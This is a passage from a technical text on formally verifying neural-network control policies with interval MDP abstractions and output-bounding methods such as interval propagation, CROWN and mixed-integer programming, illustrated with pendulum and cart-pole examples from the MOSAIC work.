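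The possible next states from one cell seldom fit exactly into another cell. Suppose the network pushes left with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. A left push ends in cell A or B, depending on the exact state, and a right push ends in C or D. The interval is then [0, 0.8] for A and B and [0, 0.4] for C and D. If failure is certain from A and B and impossible from C and D, the true failure probability is at most 0.8. But the adversary can assign 0.5 to each of A and B, which makes the bound 1. An unfolding avoids this by creating a single region that contains all the left successors. In 2025, Gracia and Lahijanian proposed keeping the fixed cells but also storing the probability of reaching the group {A, B}.

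The soundness proof needs only a small change when a successor set straddles more than one cell. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, state a condition that replaces both successor containment and probability containment. For every safe state $s$ and every action, the true probabilities of landing in each cell must form a distribution in the ambiguity set of the cell that contains $s$. The induction then groups next states by the cell they land in instead of by action, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. This version also covers continuous noise.

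### Why a lower bound needs its own calculation

An upper bound above the threshold is inconclusive, but a lower bound above it would prove the policy unsafe. Bacci and Parker note that the max-min value, which keeps the maximum over choices but has the adversary minimise, is not necessarily a lower bound, and a one-step example shows why.

Suppose a region has two parts. From one part, the system moves to a region F with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and from the other, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1. Otherwise it moves to a safe region. Only one corner of F belongs to the failure set, but all of F counts as failed under the labelling rule for upper bounds.

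| Choice of part | Adversary | Does F count as failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises | maximises | yes | 0.40 |
| maximises | minimises | yes | 0.30 |
| minimises | minimises | yes | 0.05 |
| minimises | minimises | no | 0 |

If a state in the less dangerous part of the region enters F outside the failing corner, its true probability of failing within one step is 0, so 0.30 is not a lower bound for it. The 0.30 comes from choosing the dangerous part, which does not contain this state. Minimising over the parts as well gives 0.05, which is still too high because all of F is counted as failed, although the system can enter it safely. Only the last row is valid for every state in the region.

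The max-min value is not a reliable lower bound on the failure probability of the worst state in the region either. Even with corrected labels, the argument works for only one step. At the second step, the calculation again uses the most dangerous part of the next region. Because that region is an over-approximation, the system may be unable to enter that part.

A sound lower bound $L_k(q)$ is 1 for every $k$ if all states in $q$ are failure states. For other regions $L_0(q) = 0$ and

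$$L_k(q) = \min_{c \in C(q)} \; \min_{p \in \Gamma(q,c)} \; \sum_{q'} p(q')\, L_{k-1}(q').$$

The induction runs as before with the inequalities reversed. The formula minimises over a set of distributions that includes the true one, $p^*$, so $L_k(q)$ cannot exceed the true failure probability. If $s$ is a failure state in a region that fails only in part, its true failure probability is 1, so the inequality still holds. The lower bound takes extra work because it requires transitions out of these mixed regions, which the upper bound already counts as failed. The analyst can skip this work by setting the lower bound to 0 in mixed regions, which is sound but looser.

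If the cells of a fixed partition follow the boundary of the failure set, no cell contains both failure and non-failure states, and one model gives both bounds. When the choices are control actions, as in Adams et al., the max-min calculation gives a valid lower bound on the probability of success because the designer carries out the selected action.

### A wrong environment model

The theorem applies to the system described by $E$ and $\pi$, and Bacci and Parker state that they assume the environment model is known. If the real motor pushes harder than it does in the model, the next state may lie outside the successor region. Successor containment then fails for the real system, and the true failure probability may exceed the bound.

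If each variable of the real next state is known to differ from the model's prediction by at most $\delta$, the analyst can make the proof apply to the real system by enlarging every successor region by $\delta$ on all sides. The analyst can also replace an uncertain probability with an interval. For example, if an actuator repeats an action with a probability between 0.19 and 0.21, the model can use the interval $[0.19, 0.21]$ instead of 0.2.

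Some modelling errors can be accounted for after the bound is computed. If the real and modelled probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most $\delta$ at each step, the failure probabilities over $k$ steps differ by at most $k\delta$. Suppose the pendulum's motor jams with probability 0.001 at each step, and the model ignores this. Over six steps, adding $6 \times 0.001$ to the bound of 0.057 gives 0.063, which holds for the real pendulum.

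When the dynamics are learned from data, the abstraction's ambiguity set must account for the learning error. In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025), this set contains every distribution within a certain distance of a learned estimate. The distance must cover the learning error, the variation of the estimate within a region, and the error from replacing a continuous distribution with one over regions. The abstraction's bound then holds for the real system if the assumed limit on the learning error is correct, though with real data that limit usually holds only with some statistical confidence. Without such a limit, the bound cannot be guaranteed for the real system.

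### States that leave the modelled domain

A partition has finitely many cells, but Gaussian noise can carry the system arbitrarily far. If the analyst leaves out the region beyond the partition's edge and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, the true distribution may fall outside the ambiguity set, and the bound can be too low.

The standard way to account for transitions out of the modelled domain $D$ is to add one abstract state for everything outside it. The probability of entering this state from a state $s$ is $1 - T(D \mid s)$, where $T(D \mid s)$ is the probability that the next state lies in $D$. For a region $q$, the interval for this transition must therefore contain $[1 - \max_{s \in q} T(D \mid s),\ 1 - \min_{s \in q} T(D \mid s)]$. The outside state is absorbing, and it counts as failed in the upper bound on the failure probability and as not failed in the lower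 bound.

If everything outside the domain is unsafe, the repair does not loosen the bounds. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for models that store the probability of reaching groups of cells, a single state for the whole unsafe set gives the same bounds as dividing that set into cells. If the system can leave the domain and return safely, those runs count as failures in the upper bound, and the analyst may need a larger domain.

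### Floating-point rounding

The proof uses exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that guarantees proved for a network in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a real machine. The danger is clearest for a deterministic policy that picks the action with the highest output, because rounding can change the action when two outputs are almost equal. The system may then move to a region the model left out.

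Widening the limits on the network's outputs by a proven maximum rounding error makes the theorem hold again. The abstraction then allows both actions in states close to a switch between them. The optimisation software that computes the limits also rounds numbers, so its results need a margin.

A stricter approach verifies the network's program code with its actual rounding, but current tools rarely finish. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 tasks with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another verifier, CBMC, solved 371 correctly but gave wrong answers on 121.

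Rounding also affects the solver. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested whether model checkers could determine if a probability is at most 0.5, using a small model where the true value is $0.5 + 10^{-18}$. Storm and mcsta wrongly returned true, even with algorithms that have a guaranteed stopping rule. PRISM's result depended on the chosen accuracy. The usual 64-bit format rounds the true value to exactly 0.5.

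Hartmanns's repair uses modern processors' support for choosing the direction of rounding. It rounds up when computing upper bounds and down when computing lower bounds, so rounding can loosen a bound but never make it unsound. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* extends the guarantee to the low-level code, which runs at a speed comparable to ordinary solvers. The proof covers MDPs with exact probabilities, so it does not include the adversary's sorting step in an interval MDP.

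Solver rounding is far too small to change the verdict when the six-step bound is 0.057 and the threshold is 0.1. Rounding matters more when the threshold is extremely small or the bound is almost equal to the threshold.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent network carries memory from one step to the next, so it may push left on one visit to a state and right on the next. The probability $\pi(s)(a)$ then depends on that memory as well as on $s$. Limits computed for one value of the memory do not cover the others, so probability containment fails and the theorem does not apply.

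Including the memory in the state fixes this problem. If $h$ is the content of the memory, the pair $(s,h)$ determines the network's action probabilities. After each action, the environment model and the network's update rule determine the next pair. The enlarged system is therefore a Markov process again, and the proof applies without changes.

The number of regions needed depends on the kind of memory. A policy that remembers only which of three actions it took last needs at most three times as many regions. A recurrent network with 64 memory values turns the two-variable pendulum into a system with 66 variables, and even splitting each variable's range in two would give $2^{66}$ regions, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$. An analyst can avoid this by bounding the network's outputs over every value the memory can take. This is also sound, but if the memory strongly influences the action, the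 intervals become so wide that the bound may be close to 1.

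## Bounding a network's output over a region

The soundness proof requires bounds on the network's outputs that hold at every state in a part of a region. Several methods compute such bounds, and they differ in tightness and in the amount of computation required.

A typical policy network alternates linear layers, which form weighted sums of their inputs, with an activation function that acts on each sum separately. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Write $y^{(0)} = s$ for the input, $W^{(i)}$ for the weights of layer $i$ and $b^{(i)}$ for its constants. Each hidden layer then computes

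$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} y^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad y^{(i)} = \max(0, z^{(i)}).$$

The last layer outputs its weighted sums directly. These are the network's raw scores, or logits, one for each action.

### Interval propagation

Suppose each input of a layer lies between a known lower limit $l$ and a known upper limit $u$. A weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. With $W^+$ for the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ for the negative ones, the limits on the sums are

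$$\overline{z} = W^+ u + W^- l + b, \qquad \underline{z} = W^+ l + W^- u + b.$$

ReLU is nondecreasing, so if its input lies between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, its output lies between $\max(0,\underline{z})$ and $\max(0,\overline{z})$. Repeating this for every layer gives bounds on the logits and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The pendulum network has 4,416 weights, so one region takes about 8,800 multiplications.

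The limits are sound but often loose. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x).$$

The output is the distance of $x$ from 0.5, so its true range is $[0, 0.5]$. Interval propagation gives a range of $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for both sums and $[0, 0.5]$ for both ReLU outputs, which add up to $[0, 1]$. An output of 1 would require $x = 1$ in one unit and $x = 0$ in the other. The method allows this because it keeps only the range of each unit and does not track that both depend on the same $x$.

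Splitting the input at 0.5 removes the problem. For $x$ in $[0, 0.5]$, the first unit always outputs 0 and the second lies in $[0, 0.5]$, so the sum lies in $[0, 0.5]$. The other half gives the same bounds, which are exact. In a larger network, one split rarely determines whether so many units are active, and halving the range of each of $n$ state variables produces $2^n$ boxes.

### The triangle relaxation

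A ReLU unit whose input has a fixed sign over the region is a linear function, either $y = z$ or $y = 0$. Only a unit with $l < 0 < u$ has a kink inside its range. The triangle relaxation replaces such a unit with three linear constraints:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together, the constraints enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the unit. Bacci and Parker adopted these constraints in 2020 from an earlier verifier called Planet.

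In the example, both units have $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$, so the third constraint is $y \le 0.5z + 0.25$. For the unit with $z = x - 0.5$ this gives $y_1 \le 0.5x$, and for the unit with $z = 0.5 - x$ it gives $y_2 \le 0.5 - 0.5x$. The terms in $x$ cancel in the sum, so $f(x) \le 0.5$. Neither output can be negative, so $f(x) \ge 0$, and the relaxation gives the exact range $[0, 0.5]$ without a split.

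The triangle relaxation is not always exact. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the true range of $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.25) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$ is $[0, 0.5]$. Interval propagation gives $[-0.25, 0.75]$, and the triangle relaxation gives $[-0.0625, 0.5625]$. At $x = 0.75$, the relaxation allows the first unit to output 0.5625 instead of 0.5, and the second unit's constraints do not rule this out. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) note that most current relaxations treat each unit separately in this way, as a compromise between tightness and computing time.

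Finding the largest output that satisfies all the constraints is a linear program with variables for every unit. The constraints also depend on $l$ and $u$ for each hidden unit, and solving further linear programs gives the tightest values. For the pendulum network, this means 128 programs for the second hidden layer and six for the logits, and the calculation must be repeated for each region.

### Backward linear bounds

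Verifiers of the CROWN family avoid the linear programs. They keep one line below and one line above each unit and substitute these lines backwards through the network until only the input is left. A tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, sets out the calculation. For a ReLU unit with $l < 0 < u$, the two lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

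where any slope $\alpha$ in that range is valid.

To find a lower bound on an output $F = c^\top y^{(m)}$, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Replace each unit that has a positive coefficient in $c$ with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear function of $z^{(m)}$ that never exceeds $F$.
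2. Substitute $z^{(m)} = W^{(m)} y^{(m-1)} + b^{(m)}$, which makes it a linear function of the layer before.
3. Repeat both steps until the expression has the form $F(s) \ge \underline{a}^\top s + \underline{b}$.
4. Minimise this over the box by setting each $s_i$ to its lower limit where $\underline{a}_i$ is positive and to its upper limit where it is negative.

Swapping the lines gives an upper bound. In the example, the upper lines add up to $0.5(x - 0.5) + 0.25 + 0.5(0.5 - x) + 0.25 = 0.5$, where the $x$ terms cancel as before.

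With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the two units, the lower lines add up to $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)(x - 0.5)$, so the lower bound over $[0, 1]$ is $-0.5\,|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$. Equal slopes give the exact bound of 0. Slopes of 1 and 0 give −0.5, which is sound but worse than the 0 from plain intervals. Newer versions therefore adjust the slopes by gradient steps, hence the "alpha" in the verifier's name. For given limits on the hidden units, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program over the triangles.

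One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But each unit's lines depend on its $l$ and $u$, and the tightest fast way to find those is to run a backward pass from every hidden unit too. For $m$ layers of $n$ units, the work then grows as $m^2 n^3$, compared with $m n^2$ for interval propagation. The pendulum network still needs only about 50,000 multiplications per region. For larger networks, interval propagation can provide the hidden units' limits instead. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that interval propagation is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are horizontal.

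Linear bounds computed for a large box also hold in every smaller box inside it, so one pass can serve many small cells of an abstraction. Recomputing the bounds for each cell takes longer but gives tighter limits. In the example, the upper line computed for $[0, 1]$ still gives 0.5 on the cell $[0.4, 0.6]$, while new lines for that cell give the exact value of 0.1. Jafarpour and colleagues include both variants in their method and show that the upper and lower linear bounds coincide when the box shrinks to a point.

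The approach extends to any operation that can be bounded above and below by lines or planes. For a curved function such as sine, the lines are tangents and secants (lines through two points of the curve). For a product $xy$ with both factors between 0 and 1, the bounds include $x + y - 1 \le xy \le x$. The verifier can therefore treat a policy and the dynamics of the system it controls as a single function.

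### Exact limits by mixed-integer programming

A ReLU unit is exactly linear once its phase is known, meaning whether its input is positive or negative. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) adds a variable $d$ for this phase, which may only be 0 or 1. For their randomised policies, Bacci and Parker use the "big-M" encoding, in which each unit satisfies

$$0 \le y - z \le M d, \qquad 0 \le y \le M(1 - d), \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

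If $d = 0$, the constraints force $y = z$. If $d = 1$, they force $y = 0$ and allow $z$ to lie anywhere from $-M$ to 0. Maximising a logit under these constraints, with the input confined to the region, gives its exact maximum there, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. A policy with $k$ actions needs $2k$ such programs per region, so the pendulum needs six.

The constant $M$ must be at least the largest absolute value that any unit's input can reach. If $M$ is too small, the program excludes valid inputs, and the bounds become unsound. With $M = 0.3$ in the example, the constraints exclude every $x$ below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the reported maximum is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

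A very large $M$ is safe but slow. Solvers begin by letting $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the encoding into $y \le (z + M)/2$, along with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$. With $M = 0.5$ this is the triangle from before. With $M = 100$ it allows each unit in the example to output about 50, so the solver starts with almost no information and has to try more phases. It therefore pays to compute $l$ and $u$ for each unit beforehand with a cheaper method and to use

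$$y \le z - l\,d, \qquad y \le u\,(1 - d)$$

in place of the constraints with $M$. Letting $d$ vary between 0 and 1 then gives exactly the triangle relaxation, and units with a fixed sign need no $d$ at all. A verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake that prepares its programs in this way was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier, according to the literature review by Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

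In the worst case the solver must still go through every combination of phases. The pendulum network has 128 hidden units, which gives up to $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) combinations. In practice most units have a fixed sign on a small region, and the solver discards whole groups of combinations at once. If the solver runs out of time, the analyst can use the bound it has proved so far, which is sound, but not the best solution it has found, because a better one may exist.

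### What current verifiers handle

Li and colleagues judge that mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics cards, and that they suit only fairly shallow networks with ReLU-like units. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, instead combines backward linear bounds with branch and bound. To prove that a function $F$ is positive on a box, the program first looks for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes a lower bound on $F$ for the whole box. If that bound is not positive, it starts the branch and bound, which cuts the box in two, bounds $F$ on each half and repeats this on any half whose bound is still not positive. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or, when the time limit runs out, "unknown".

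A graphics card can process tens of thousands of these boxes at once. The supported operations include ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine, products and quotients, convolutions, maxima, and the softmax function that randomised policies use. Splitting the input works best when there are few state variables, as in most of the control problems here.

Some newer tools produce tighter limits but with a weaker guarantee. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, estimates the ranges of hidden units from samples and uses them to tighten the linear bounds with almost no extra computation. The resulting limits are sound only with a certain probability. For an interval MDP, the chances of error add up over the regions. If each of 10,000 regions has a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong limit, the model has up to a 1 percent chance of containing at least one. The failure bound therefore has a confidence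 level, as a simulation result does.

### Finding parts with one constant action

A deterministic policy takes the action with the highest score, so the analyst needs to know which actions the network picks in a region. Bacci and Parker find out by adding a layer to the network. For each action $a$, the new layer can compute

$$g_a(s) = \max_{a' \ne a} z_{a'}(s) - z_a(s),$$

which is negative where the network picks $a$ and positive where it picks something else. They then bound $g_a$ over the region. If the upper bound is below zero, the network picks $a$ everywhere in it. If the lower bound is above zero, it never picks $a$. Otherwise they halve the region along its longest side and examine both halves.

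As an illustration, let the score for "right" be the function $f$ from the earlier example and the score for "left" be 0.2 everywhere. The network then pushes right when $x$ is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Here $g_{\text{right}} = 0.2 - f$, and interval propagation gives the following for the left half of the input range:

| Piece | Limits on $g_{\text{right}}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.3, 0.2] | split |
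| [0, 0.25] | [−0.3, −0.05] | always right |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.05, 0.2] | split |
| [0.375, 0.5] | [0.075, 0.2] | always left |
| [0.25, 0.375] | [−0.05, 0.075] | split |
| [0.3125, 0.375] | [0.0125, 0.075] | always left |
| [0.25, 0.3125] | [−0.05, 0.0125] | undecided |

The last piece contains the switch at 0.3. However often the search splits it, some piece will still contain or touch the switch, so the search needs a minimum piece size at which to stop. Bacci and Parker's search stops at a given precision, but they do not say how the undecided pieces enter the finite model. Their pseudocode creates transitions only for pieces on which the action is certain. Implemented literally, it would leave the undecided pieces without successors after an early stop, and the failure bound could be too low.

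To preserve soundness, the abstraction gives an undecided piece one choice for every action that the bounds have not ruled out. In the example, the piece $[0.25, 0.3125]$ gets one choice for "left" and one for "right", each with successors computed from the whole piece. Whichever action the network picks at a state in the piece, one of the choices matches it, so the soundness proof still applies. This also handles ties between scores.

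The extra choices often loosen the result only a little. If the network switches actions inside a small piece, both actions occur there, and the model only allows each one at states near those where the network picks it. The result can loosen more when the network never picks one of the actions in the piece but the bounds are too loose to rule it out. A tighter method may then rule out that action without another split.

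The number of undecided pieces depends on the length or area of the boundary between actions. A diagonal boundary across a square crosses 64 of the 4,096 cells in a 64-by-64 grid. Halving the cell width doubles the number of crossed cells for the pendulum, which has two variables, but multiplies it by about eight for a pole on a cart, which has four. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues note in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that listing all regions where an arbitrary network has a given property is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Bacci and Parker store every examined piece in a search tree for boxes, so when a later region overlaps an earlier one, the program analyses only the new part.

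### Limits on the probabilities of a randomised policy

A randomised policy converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(s)(a_j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{z_i - z_j}}.$$

The right-hand form shows that the probability of $a_j$ rises with its own logit and falls with every other logit. If each logit $z_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the probability is therefore highest when $z_j$ is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

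$$\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{u_i}} \;\le\; \pi(s)(a_j) \;\le\; \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{l_i}}.$$

With two logits that both lie in $[0, 1]$, the limits on each action's probability are $1/(1 + e) \approx 0.27$ and $e/(e + 1) \approx 0.73$. These are the best possible limits if the logits can vary independently. But if the two logits are always equal and rise together from 0 to 1 across the region, each action has probability 0.5 at every state, and the limits are far too wide. The logits of a trained network can easily shift together like this, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

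The repair is to bound the differences of the logits. Let $\underline{d}_{ij}$ and $\overline{d}_{ij}$ be a lower and an upper limit on $z_i - z_j$ over the region. Then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{\overline{d}_{ij}}} \;\le\; \pi(s)(a_j) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{\underline{d}_{ij}}}.$$

For the two equal logits, the difference is always 0, and both limits are exactly 0.5. A difference of logits is just another weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so every method in this section can bound it directly. Bacci's review describes an earlier verifier by Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess that checks whether one class is more probable than another by a given factor. The verifier compares the difference of their logits with the logarithm of that factor.

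For a policy with $k$ actions, computing exact bounds on all pairwise differences between logits takes $k(k-1)$ mixed-integer programs, while bounding each logit separately takes $2k$. For the pendulum's three actions both numbers are six, so the tighter bounds require no additional programs. With ten actions the numbers are 90 and 20.

For two actions, exact bounds on the difference between their logits give exact bounds on the probabilities. With more actions, the probability bounds are somewhat loose, because the smallest differences may occur at different states. Suppose three logits are $0$, $t$ and $-t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. The true probability of the action with logit 0 lies between 0.24 and 0.33, while the formula gives bounds of 0.16 and 0.58. Splitting the region into smaller pieces tightens these bounds. The bounds on differences also work for deterministic policies, since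 an action is impossible in a piece if some other action's score is always higher there.

### An error in the published softmax formula

Bacci and Parker compute the limits from separate logits, but their printed formula for the upper limit wrongly uses $1 - l_i$ instead of $l_i$ for the logits of the other actions. With two logits in $[0, 1]$, it gives an upper limit of $e/(e + e) = 0.5$. This is correct if the two logits are always equal, but if they vary independently, the probability can reach 0.73.

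The error can be much larger. If one logit is fixed at 0 and the other at −3, the first action has probability 0.95, but the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.018. When every $l_i$ is at least 0.5, the formula's limit is safe because it is either exact or too high. But logits are often negative, so the formula is unsafe to use.

The same formula appears in Bacci's thesis, so it isn't a typesetting slip in the paper alone, but it is probably still a mistake in the write-up. The sentence before it correctly states that the exponential function preserves the order of the limits, which leads to $l_i$. Subtracting from 1 makes sense for probabilities but not for logits, which have no fixed range. The program also compares regions with sampled probabilities, where upper limits as wrong as 0.018 would have stood out. Confirming that the program used the correct formula would require checking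 its code. If it did not, the published failure bounds for randomised policies, including the 0.057 for the pendulum, would not be guaranteed.

### Boxes, octagons and template polyhedra

The shape of the regions affects both the number of pieces and the tightness of the limits. A template polyhedron is a set of states defined by upper limits on a fixed list of directions $\Delta$:

$$\{\, s : \langle \delta, s \rangle \le h_\delta \ \text{ for all } \delta \in \Delta \,\},$$

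where $\langle \delta, s \rangle$ is the weighted sum of the state variables with weights $\delta$. A box uses only the directions of the variables themselves, each with both signs, which makes $2n$ limits for $n$ variables. An octagon adds the sums and differences of every pair of variables, for a total of $2n^2$. For the pendulum this means 4 limits for a box and 8 for an octagon, and for a pole on a cart 8 and 32.

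Octagons can follow the motion of a system more closely than boxes. Suppose a position $x$ and a speed $v$ both lie in $[0, 1]$, and in one step the position grows by $v$ while the speed stays the same. The square of possible states becomes a slanted parallelogram with area 1. The smallest box around it is $[0, 2] \times [0, 1]$, with area 2. An octagon can also bound $x - v$ between 0 and 1, which describes the parallelogram exactly. After another step, the parallelogram slants at an angle that the octagon's sides cannot match, and the smallest enclosing octagon has area 2, compared with 3 for the box.

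Slanted sides also help separate areas where a policy behaves differently. In a cruise-control example, Bacci divided part of the state space into pieces on which the policy's probabilities varied little. This took 450 boxes or 334 octagons, but only 25 pieces when Bacci changed the octagons' slopes to match the boundary where the network switches behaviour. The gain depends on the policy. For a test function shaped like a bell curve, which has no straight boundary to follow, octagons reduced the number of pieces only from 121 to 111. Shapes that fit the policy well may still fit the motion poorly. In a seven-step cruise-control test with merged regions, adapted shapes gave a failure bound of 0.47, while boxes gave 0.084.

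The shape of the region also limits which methods can be used. A mixed-integer program accepts any template polyhedron, because the polyhedron's sides are linear constraints on the input. Finding a successor region takes one optimisation for each direction, so for a pole on a cart, octagons need four times as many optimisations as boxes. Interval propagation and α,β-CROWN's search start from boxes. Enclosing an octagon in a box is sound but adds states from outside the octagon. Li and colleagues describe a way to exclude these states, in which the verifier proves that each state in the enclosing box either lies outside the region or has the required property. The search can then discard a box once its bounds show that it lies entirely outside the octagon.

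## Policies that choose among finitely many actions

Once the analyst has reliable bounds on the network's outputs over each region, they can build those bounds into a finite model. This is simplest when the policy picks from a short list of actions and the motion itself has no noise. Each concrete state then has only a few possible successors, and the analyst can follow whole regions forward one action at a time. The only randomness comes from actuators that sometimes misfire or from a policy that samples its action.

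### Faulty actuators

Bacci and Parker (2020) describe faults with a function $f$ that maps each action $a$ to a probability distribution over the sequences of actions that the actuators may carry out instead during one time step. If an action fails with probability $p$, then $f(a)$ assigns probability $p$ to the empty sequence and $1-p$ to $a$. If an action is "sticky", meaning it sometimes happens twice, then $f(a)$ assigns probability $p$ to $aa$ and $1-p$ to $a$. The environment model applies the actions in order, so $E(s,aa) = E(E(s,a),a)$. The model checks for failure only at the end of the time step, so it would miss a dangerous state that occurs only between the two actions.

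The analyst splits each region $q$ into parts $q_c$ on which the network always picks the same action $a_c$. The probability of moving to region $q'$ from that part is

$$P(q,c,q') = \sum_{w \,:\, \hat{E}(q_c,w)=q'} f(a_c)(w),$$

where $w$ runs over the possible action sequences and $\hat{E}(q_c,w)$ is a region that contains every state the sequence can lead to. The fault probabilities are known numbers and are the same everywhere in the part. The only unknown is which part contains the state, and the choices cover that, so an ordinary MDP is enough.

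As an example, take a point on a line that moves one unit left or right at each step and fails when it is more than 1.5 units from zero. The network pushes right if the position is below 0.5 and left otherwise, and each push happens twice with probability 0.2. The region $[0, 1]$ has two parts:

| Part | Action | After a single push (0.8) | After a double push (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | right | [1, 1.5] | [2, 2.5], failed |
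| [0.5, 1] | left | [−0.5, 0] | [−1.5, −1] |

From the left half, the point fails with probability 0.2 in the first step. If it survives, it is in $[1, 1.5]$, where neither a single nor a double push to the left can make it fail, so the two-step failure probability is also 0.2. From the right half, the point cannot fail in the first step. But a single push leads to $[-0.5, 0]$, and a double push to the right from there ends in $[1.5, 2]$, which counts as failed, so the two-step failure probability is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The MDP's bound for the whole region is the larger number, 0.2. Making each half a separate start region gives the smaller bound of 0.16 for the right half.

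### The MOSAIC experiments

Bacci and Parker implemented this construction in a program called MOSAIC and tested it on the pendulum and on a pole balanced on a moving cart. They trained both networks, each with three hidden layers of 64 units, using deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the long-term value of each action and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Training lasted 6,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps and included the 0.2 chance of a double action, so the networks could learn to allow for it.

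MOSAIC unfolds the model forward from the start regions, with one successor box for every part and fault outcome. The paper describes this box as the one spanned by the successors of the corners. The corners are enough only if each next-state variable always rises or always falls with each current-state variable. For the function $x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, both corners give 1, but $x = 0$ gives 0. The program, however, uses an interval arithmetic library, which bounds each operation separately and can handle such cases.

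The horizon was seven steps for both systems. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 states, and 50 rounds of refinement raised this to about 225,000. With two outcomes per step, the tree from a single start state has at most 255 states over seven steps, so the unrefined model was about as large as 630 such trees. The cart-pole model had up to about 75,000 states, although the system has four variables instead of two. The size of an unfolding depends more on how often a region contains states where the policy chooses different actions than on the number of variables. Computation took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart-pole on a four-core desktop computer.

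The result is a map of the start states, with an upper bound on the failure probability for each piece. On the pendulum map, one side had a bound of zero, and refinement found more safe areas. Large parts of the cart-pole's start region had bounds close to zero. A bound of exactly zero means that no combination of single and double pushes over seven steps leads to failure, so it holds for any probability of a double push, not only for 0.2.

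In his thesis, Bacci compared the size of the pendulum model with the size of a list of every state to three decimal places. The comparison stops after six steps because listing the states for more steps took over five hours. A start box 0.1 wide in both variables already contains 10,201 such points.

### Why a randomised policy needs intervals

Now suppose the point on the line has reliable actuators but its network chooses actions at random. At position $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the network chooses to push right with probability $0.9 - 0.8x$ and left otherwise. This probability is different at every position, so no part of the region has a single probability that could go into an MDP, however finely the region is split. An interval MDP needs only the lowest and highest probabilities in each part.

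Without a split, the probability interval for a push to the right is $[0.1, 0.9]$. The successor region is $[1, 2]$, which counts as failed because some of its states are more than 1.5 units from zero, so the one-step bound is 0.9. After a split at 0.5, the left half moves to $[1, 1.5]$, which is safe, and the right half moves to $[1.5, 2]$ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The bound drops to 0.5, which is also the true worst case, since a point just to the right of 0.5 fails with a probability just under 0.5. The split lowers the bound by narrowing the interval and by separating the dangerous successors from the safe ones.

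An MDP could represent the same uncertainty with one choice for each corner of the set of action distributions the adversary can pick from. With two actions, this set has only two corners, which here are pushing right with probability 0.1 and with probability 0.5. With three actions, it can have six, while intervals still need only two numbers per transition.

A system can have both a randomised policy and faulty actuators. Multiplying the limits of their probabilities loses precision. Suppose the network pushes right with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 and left otherwise, every push happens twice with probability 0.2, and the system fails after a double push to the right or a single push to the left. The highest probability of a double push to the right is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and that of a single push to the left is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. An adversary that can pick both gets a failure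 probability of 0.58. But the two values cannot occur together, because the network would have to push right with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The true worst case is $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. Adding an intermediate state for each action recovers this value, because the adversary then picks the action's probability from its interval and the fault follows with its exact probability.

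### How the 2022 study builds its model

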